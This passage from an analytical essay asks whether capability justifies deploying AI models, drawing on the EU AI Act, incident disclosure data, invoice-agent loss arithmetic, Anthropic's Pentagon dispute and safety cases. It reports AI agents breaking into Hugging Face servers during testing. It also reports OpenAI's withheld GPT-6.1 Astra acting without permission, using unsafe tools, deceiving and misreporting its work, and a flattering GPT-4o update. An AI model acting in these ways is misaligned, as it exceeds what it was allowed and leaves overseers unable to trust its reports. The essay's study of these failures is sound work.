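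The Act deals with part of this gap by moving responsibility to the employer. A business that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original developer has to cooperate, for instance by supplying documents, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This makes sense for a large company with lawyers, but a small firm whose manager tries a chatbot may not realise that it has become the provider of a high-risk system.

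Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which the Act defines by the wide range of tasks they can do. Their makers must document each model's intended tasks and accepted uses. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce very large-scale risks, including those from development, and report serious incidents. Including development could matter for an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing and involved no customer.

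These rules suit language models better than rules based on intended purpose, because they start from what a model can do. But they target disasters that affect many people at once. Both sets of rules could fail to cover a wrong answer about a headache, since the assistant has no medical purpose and the error harms one patient at a time.

### What disclosures leave out

Outsiders can't judge whether a company should have foreseen a harm without knowing which model it was running, what instructions it had given and what its staff had already seen, and companies seldom publish all of this. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems and so benefits when businesses worry about them, keeps a list of cases in which agents did harm that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the 59 cases on the list as of 30 October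 2026, which date from July 2025 to September 2026.

Only 24 per cent of the disclosures (about 14) fully explained the root cause, and just 12 per cent (about seven) named the exact model and version. Across all the cases, companies did not fully reveal 92 per cent of what Manifold considers the core details of an agent's setup, such as its system prompt and reasoning settings. Manifold chose the details and did the scoring itself, so the percentages depend on its judgement. The general pattern is still believable, because even OpenAI's unusually long report on Hugging Face left out the instructions.

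Some of the gaps have a reasonable explanation. Describing exactly how an agent broke in may help the next attacker, and Jack Nelson, a security chief quoted by IT Brew, thinks companies may need to warn users of the affected software before they tell the public. These concerns could justify delaying the technical details, but they are a weaker reason for leaving out the model's name.

The incidents are also hard to count. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about 340 in one month, while Manifold found 59 in 15 months. The two must be counting very different things, and a business could not use either figure to estimate how likely its own agent is to go wrong.

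Manifold also found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, counting from the agent's first action. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". The delay depends heavily on what counts as the first action. OpenAI admitted responsibility ten days after its agents got into Hugging Face, but it didn't tell the public about the agents' board until 5 August, 85 days after the first message there on 12 May.

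## Does being able to do a task justify using a model for it?

Companies and their critics usually argue about who should have foreseen a harm after it has happened. By then somebody has already given the model the job, often because it did the job well in a demonstration. The argument against deciding that way is short:

1. A model is capable of a task if it can succeed at least some of the time under favourable conditions.
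2. Using it for that task is justifiable only if its failures are acceptable, there is evidence of how it performs in the actual setting, and some person or organisation will answer for the results.
3. Capability supplies none of these.
4. So capability alone does not justify use.

A demonstration that an agent can book a flight doesn't show whether a failure would mean a missed discount or 40 tickets to the wrong city. Evidence from one setting may also not apply in another. In the Oxford medical trial, models that were good at identifying conditions on their own did not measurably help the people who consulted them. Even a highly capable model can't pay compensation, lose a licence or appear in court.

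A success rate of 99.99 per cent counts in favour of using a model, but this is consistent with premise 3 because the figure is a claim about reliability, which somebody had to measure over many runs. Premise 2 needs a qualification, because the evidence should be in proportion to the stakes. Asking a model for a limerick to put in a birthday card, for example, doesn't require a trial first.

### Would the objection survive a perfect model?

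People who say that a model shouldn't do some job may mean that it isn't reliable enough yet, or that nobody should hand that job to a machine. We can tell these objections apart by imagining that the model never makes a mistake, because only the second, which is about legitimacy, would remain.

In "Against Predictive Optimization" (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examined software that predicts what individuals will do and uses those predictions to decide how to treat them, such as whether to grant a defendant bail. Sellers defend such systems mainly by citing their accuracy. The paper lists seven recurring flaws. Some concern accuracy, such as data from one population failing to describe another, but others would remain however accurate the predictions became. Even if the software correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, the judge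 still doesn't know whether a text message reminder would have been enough to prevent it. The defendant may also be unable to contest the prediction, because it concerns something that hasn't happened.

The legitimacy objection is harder to establish, because people disagree about which decisions a machine may make. Parole boards also predict reoffending, so anyone who objects only when software does it has to explain the difference. One possible answer is that a prisoner can question a board's reasons but not a numerical score. That answer would be weaker if the software accurately explained its scores, so some objections about legitimacy may depend on what the technology can do.

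The two objections also call for different remedies. The developer of an unreliable model can improve it and try again, but if the use is illegitimate, a better model may do more harm because more people will trust it.

### Two agents that succeed 98 per cent of the time

Suppose two agents pay invoices, and each gets 98 per cent of them right. When agent A fails, putting the mistake right costs $10. Agent B's failures cost the same, except that one invoice in 1,000 leads to a loss of $100,000, perhaps because the agent pays a fraudster. The expected loss follows from these figures:

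| Out of 1,000 invoices | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 980 | 980 |
| Failures that cost $10 | 20 | 19 |
| Failures that cost $100,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected loss per invoice | $0.20 | $100.19 |

A buyer who compared only success rates would see no difference between two agents whose losses differ by a factor of 500. A test might not reveal the gap in losses either, because a trial of 500 invoices has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of agent B's expensive mistakes.

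Fixing agent B's cheap failures hardly reduces its expected loss. If its developer eliminated ten of the 19, the success rate would rise to 99 per cent, but the expected loss would fall by only ten cents. Adding software that blocks any payment above $1,000 instead would leave the success rate unchanged and cut the expected loss to $1.19.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the agent saves. If it saves $5 of a clerk's time on each invoice, agent A gains an average of $4.80 per invoice and agent B loses about $95. But if the company's customers bear the $100,000 loss, agent B will still look worth buying to the company. The average also doesn't show how likely a firm is to be ruined. A firm with $50,000 in the bank that gives agent B 1,000 invoices has a 63 per cent chance of a loss it can't pay.

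### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic cited reliability in refusing a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company had signed a contract with the department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Amodei refused to allow two uses (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

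One was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" for this, and that using them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and said the department had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. This objection could therefore expire. (He added that the weapons would need oversight and safeguards that don't exist yet, which is partly a point about who would be answerable.)

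The other was mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values. He was concerned that AI can assemble scattered records, which the government can already buy without a warrant, into a full picture of anybody's life. A more reliable model would make this worse, because he objected to the picture itself and not only to any errors in it.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no wish to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. But he also said that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. If we take him at his word, Anthropic's exceptions would have hardly restricted the Pentagon, so the dispute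 was mainly about who sets the limits.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply chain risk. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in military work, and officials normally reserve it for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

In court, the government made its own argument about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a warning from Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use. They feared that people could die if the model refused a request during a mission. Some of this evidence was weak. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply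 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped a claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivering it. Still, a soldier can't rely on equipment that might attack the wrong target or stop working because its supplier disapproves. Both sides could be right about Claude, and if they are, it should not be used in an autonomous weapon.

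#### What the critics said

Anthropic's political critics mostly ignored the question of reliability and challenged an unelected company's authority over the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed a brief supporting the government. In a statement from the institute, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

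Thayer is right that a supplier's refusal matters more once an army depends on the product, but "veto" is too strong a word when the customer can go elsewhere. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. So one company's refusal keeps Claude out of a weapon, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from trying a rival's model that may be no more reliable.

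Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, complained in November that Anthropic's terms are useless to a supply chain full of weapons makers because they forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. The restrictions Michael described are much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. Amodei also said that neither exception had held up the military's use of Claude. Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate without seeing the contract.

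After the refusal, some defence contractors stopped using Anthropic's models, and the company told a court that the government was harming it irreparably. A sceptic could still argue that the refusal cost Anthropic little, because the $200 million contract was small compared with its annualised revenue of $14 billion that February, and Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on the app's success when it refused.

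#### The courts

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels separately. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one label as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, and that the president and the secretary must balance the competing dangers. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent, but the majority disagreed.

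On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

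Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Amodei's statement gave no failure rate and no threshold that would change his mind, so readers have to take much of his claim on trust. It is believable because companies seldom give up business by understating how well their products work, and because the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in ordinary office tasks gives no reason to expect better on a battlefield. But the evidence on Claude's reliability and the case for the Pentagon's authority to decide are independent of each other.

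### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, but on 28 September it said that it would not. Its tests had found that the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at keeping within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done.

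Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. An agent that looks for another way when a tool fails will finish more tasks, but it may also do so when it lacks permission. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would therefore have recorded the new model as an improvement.

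The misreporting may be the more serious fault. Someone who supervises an agent usually reads its summary of the work, not every command it ran, so an inaccurate summary keeps them from catching the agent's other mistakes.

This decision was an improvement on OpenAI's 2025 release of the flattering GPT-4o update, which went ahead although some testers felt uneasy about it. But the company was judging its own product, and Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify what the bar is. The decision was also blunt, since a version without tools could have answered questions without acting on anybody's behalf. However, OpenAI had designed the model for long jobs with little human help, and the fault was a central problem for those jobs.

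Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a delay of just over seven weeks, and described it as its most capable model for complex professional work. The release doesn't in itself show that OpenAI has fixed the fault.

### People make mistakes too

The case against relying on capability has so far rested on comparing models with an ideal. A defender of wider use would say we should compare them with whoever would otherwise do the work. Clerks pay fraudsters, tired doctors miss bleeding on the brain, and soldiers shoot the wrong people. If a model would do better, insisting on near-perfection leaves the work to somebody worse.

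This is correct, and it can reverse the conclusion about the invoices. If human clerks make the $100,000 mistake once in every 500 invoices, the average loss is $200 an invoice, and agent B would halve it. If they make it once in every 5,000, agent B would lose about five times as much as they do. Anyone who asks for the model's failure rate should therefore also ask for the clerks' failure rate, which many organisations have never measured.

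A model has to be compared with what people would actually use instead, and it has to show a benefit over that alternative, which it didn't in the Oxford trial. Even a real improvement may not justify using a model if the objection is about legitimacy. The language model that Ganguli and colleagues tested on predicting reoffending wrongly flagged fewer people than the commercial program did, and they still thought nobody should use it.

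Human mistakes are also more varied. Clerks at a thousand firms will misread different invoices on different days. If all those firms use one model and it misreads a new invoice format, they may all pay the wrong amount in the same week. Two systems with the same average loss can therefore have very different worst weeks, and banks and hospitals can cope more easily with errors spread over time than with many at once.

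### The cost of waiting

Caution can also lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital tool would prevent ten deaths a month and cause two. Delaying it for six months to make it safer would result in a net loss of 48 lives. If the improved tool caused only one death a month, it would take 48 months of use to make up for the delay. A list of AI incidents would include the people the tool harmed but not those who died waiting for it, so a regulator who reads only incident reports will wait too long.

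The weak point in this reasoning is the source of the numbers. We can know that the tool prevents ten deaths and causes two only if somebody has tested it in a hospital, which is what premise 2 requires. The argument is a strong reason to act quickly on good evidence. Without that evidence, the tool might just as well prevent two deaths and cause ten, and a demonstration can't show which is true.

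The calculations also depend on the assumption that a life saved cancels out a life lost. That may be reasonable for a hospital choosing between treatments for its own patients, but it is much harder to accept when one group benefits and another is harmed, as with a weapon that protects soldiers by endangering civilians.

### Learning from release

Because testing has limits, OpenAI releases systems gradually and corrects them in response to what happens, an approach known as iterative deployment. In 2023 the company argued that it can't predict every beneficial use of its technology or every abuse, so learning from real use is a necessary part of making it safe. The evidence largely supports this. Users found skills in GPT-3 that its developers didn't know about, and no laboratory test would have shown how rental agents respond to 200,000 similar complaints.

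If the aim of a release is to learn how a model behaves, the release should be no larger than that learning requires. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses. A release limited to 30,000 uses has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and on average three people will receive the dangerous advice. In a full release with ten million uses a day, about 1,000 people would receive it on the first day, and the developer would learn very little from the extra cases.

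Gradual release also works only if somebody checks for the right problems. In its small trial of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI checked whether users liked the model, so it missed the flattery. Some effects appear only when many people use a model. Letting agents will cope with similar letters from 200 tenants, so a small release would have been falsely reassuring. The only way to discover such effects is to expand slowly and keep monitoring how the model affects people who are not customers.

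When a model gives bad advice, the developer learns from the mistake and keeps the subscription fees, while the person who followed the advice suffers the harm. Volunteers in a medical trial know that they are in one, agree to the risk, and have doctors monitoring them, whereas most people who use a chatbot have agreed to terms they didn't read. Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Those agents were still being tested, which shows that delaying a release doesn't protect everybody either.

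A developer could make gradual release fairer by telling early users that they are testing the system and compensating anyone it harms, including people who never used it. Having to pay compensation would also give the developer a reason to keep the early stages small. Gradual release is still useful without those conditions, but users and bystanders then bear some of the losses from the developer's research.

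### Human review

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish augmentation, where a tool assists a person who reviews its output, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They write that tools used for augmentation can be less reliable because of this review. Programmers, for example, have widely adopted coding assistants even though they make plenty of mistakes.

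Suppose a person checks each of agent B's payments at a cost of $2. If the checker catches 95 per cent of every kind of mistake, the expected loss falls from $100.19 to $5.01, and the total cost is about $7. If a bored checker catches only half of them, the total is about $52. Both totals exceed the $5 the agent saves. The $1,000 payment limit does better, leaving an expected loss of $1.19 without anyone having to check. But the limit blocks only the kind of disaster it was designed for, and a person may notice problems that nobody anticipated.

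Human review of a model's output works best when checking is much easier than doing the work. A programmer can run the tests, and a lawyer can look up a case in a minute. Checking whether a hospital can do without a contract takes nearly as much knowledge as making the decision, so the reviewer may simply agree with the model. The reviewer also needs the power to reject the output and enough time to examine it. This matters most for weapons, where a person who must approve targets faster than he can examine them isn't really reviewing them.

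Human review does reduce the risk from an agent's mistakes, but Rabanser and colleagues say they know of little work on how well people and agents cooperate over tasks with many steps. A company that relies on review should therefore measure how many mistakes its own reviewers catch, which it can do by adding known errors to the work they check.

### What could justify use

These replies show that a model should be compared with the real alternative, that delay has drawbacks, and that some evidence can come only from use. They change what is needed to justify using a model, but they don't show that demonstrating it can do the task is enough. Several practices together could supply the rest of the justification.

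#### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring greater reliability from agents that work more independently. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

A rough threshold follows from the expected loss. Suppose an organisation will accept an average loss of $1 per use. The highest acceptable failure rate is then $1 divided by the cost of a failure, and a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of failures raises it tenfold. The rule of three then gives the number of trials without a failure needed to demonstrate that rate:

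| Cost of one failure | Highest failure rate, working alone | Highest failure rate, with the reviewer | Trials needed to show it can work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 10 | any | about 30 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

The last row matches the upper end of a range in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to the US standards agency NIST. They expect agents working alone in critical infrastructure to need success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and say no current agent comes close. They also point out that "newer is not always more reliable", so a deployer should repeat the tests after every update.

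Agents may reach these levels sooner than that suggests. The Princeton researchers calculate that if reliability kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100 per cent in about three years. They expect progress to slow, because they think the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be as hard as the one from 90 to 99. This is a guess based on experience, and they say they could be wrong.

Meeting a threshold is necessary but isn't enough to justify using a model. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user doesn't want, and a developer can train a model to score well on the measure without fixing the underlying faults.

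#### Trials in the setting

An airline could have an agent recommend a decision on every refund claim for a month while its staff decide as usual, without seeing the recommendations. The airline would learn how well the agent handles real customers' wording and how often the staff are wrong, and no customer would be worse off. It could then let the agent settle claims below $50 and raise the limit if the results remained good. A trial of a medical chatbot has to include patients as well as the model.

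#### Safety cases

Some serious failures are too rare for any trial to rule out. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore rely partly on an aircraft's design to show that it is safe. If an aircraft has two independent controls and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Two copies of one language model checking each other's work would not meet this condition, because they may share the same blind spot.

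A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that no single mistake can cost more than $1,000. The supporting claims would be that the payment software rejects larger sums, that the agent has no other way to move money, and that it can't split a large payment into many small ones. A critic can challenge each supporting claim. The third is the most likely to be false, and a hurried engineer could easily overlook it.

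In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted possible safety cases for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or, for future systems, that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Gains in capability are usually a selling point, but every gain weakens the argument from inability, so a developer who relied on that argument for last year's model may need a completely new case for this year's.

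In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the document as paperwork. A company that writes a safety case for a product it has already promised to investors will be tempted to do the same, so somebody independent should have the time to look for flaws in it and the authority to reject it.

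#### Limited release and the power to withdraw

A limited release keeps the number of people at risk small while evidence builds up. It needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop it, because people who have just launched something tend to explain away bad news. It also needs a named person who can stop it without the sales department's approval, and a way to undo what the system has already done, which is much harder for a leaked medical record than for a mistaken refund.

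A system gets harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but the order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. According to Freedom Bunker, the US military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed. An airline that dismissed its refund staff once the agent seemed to work would be in a similar position. To be able to switch the agent off, an airline has to keep employing some people who can still do the job.
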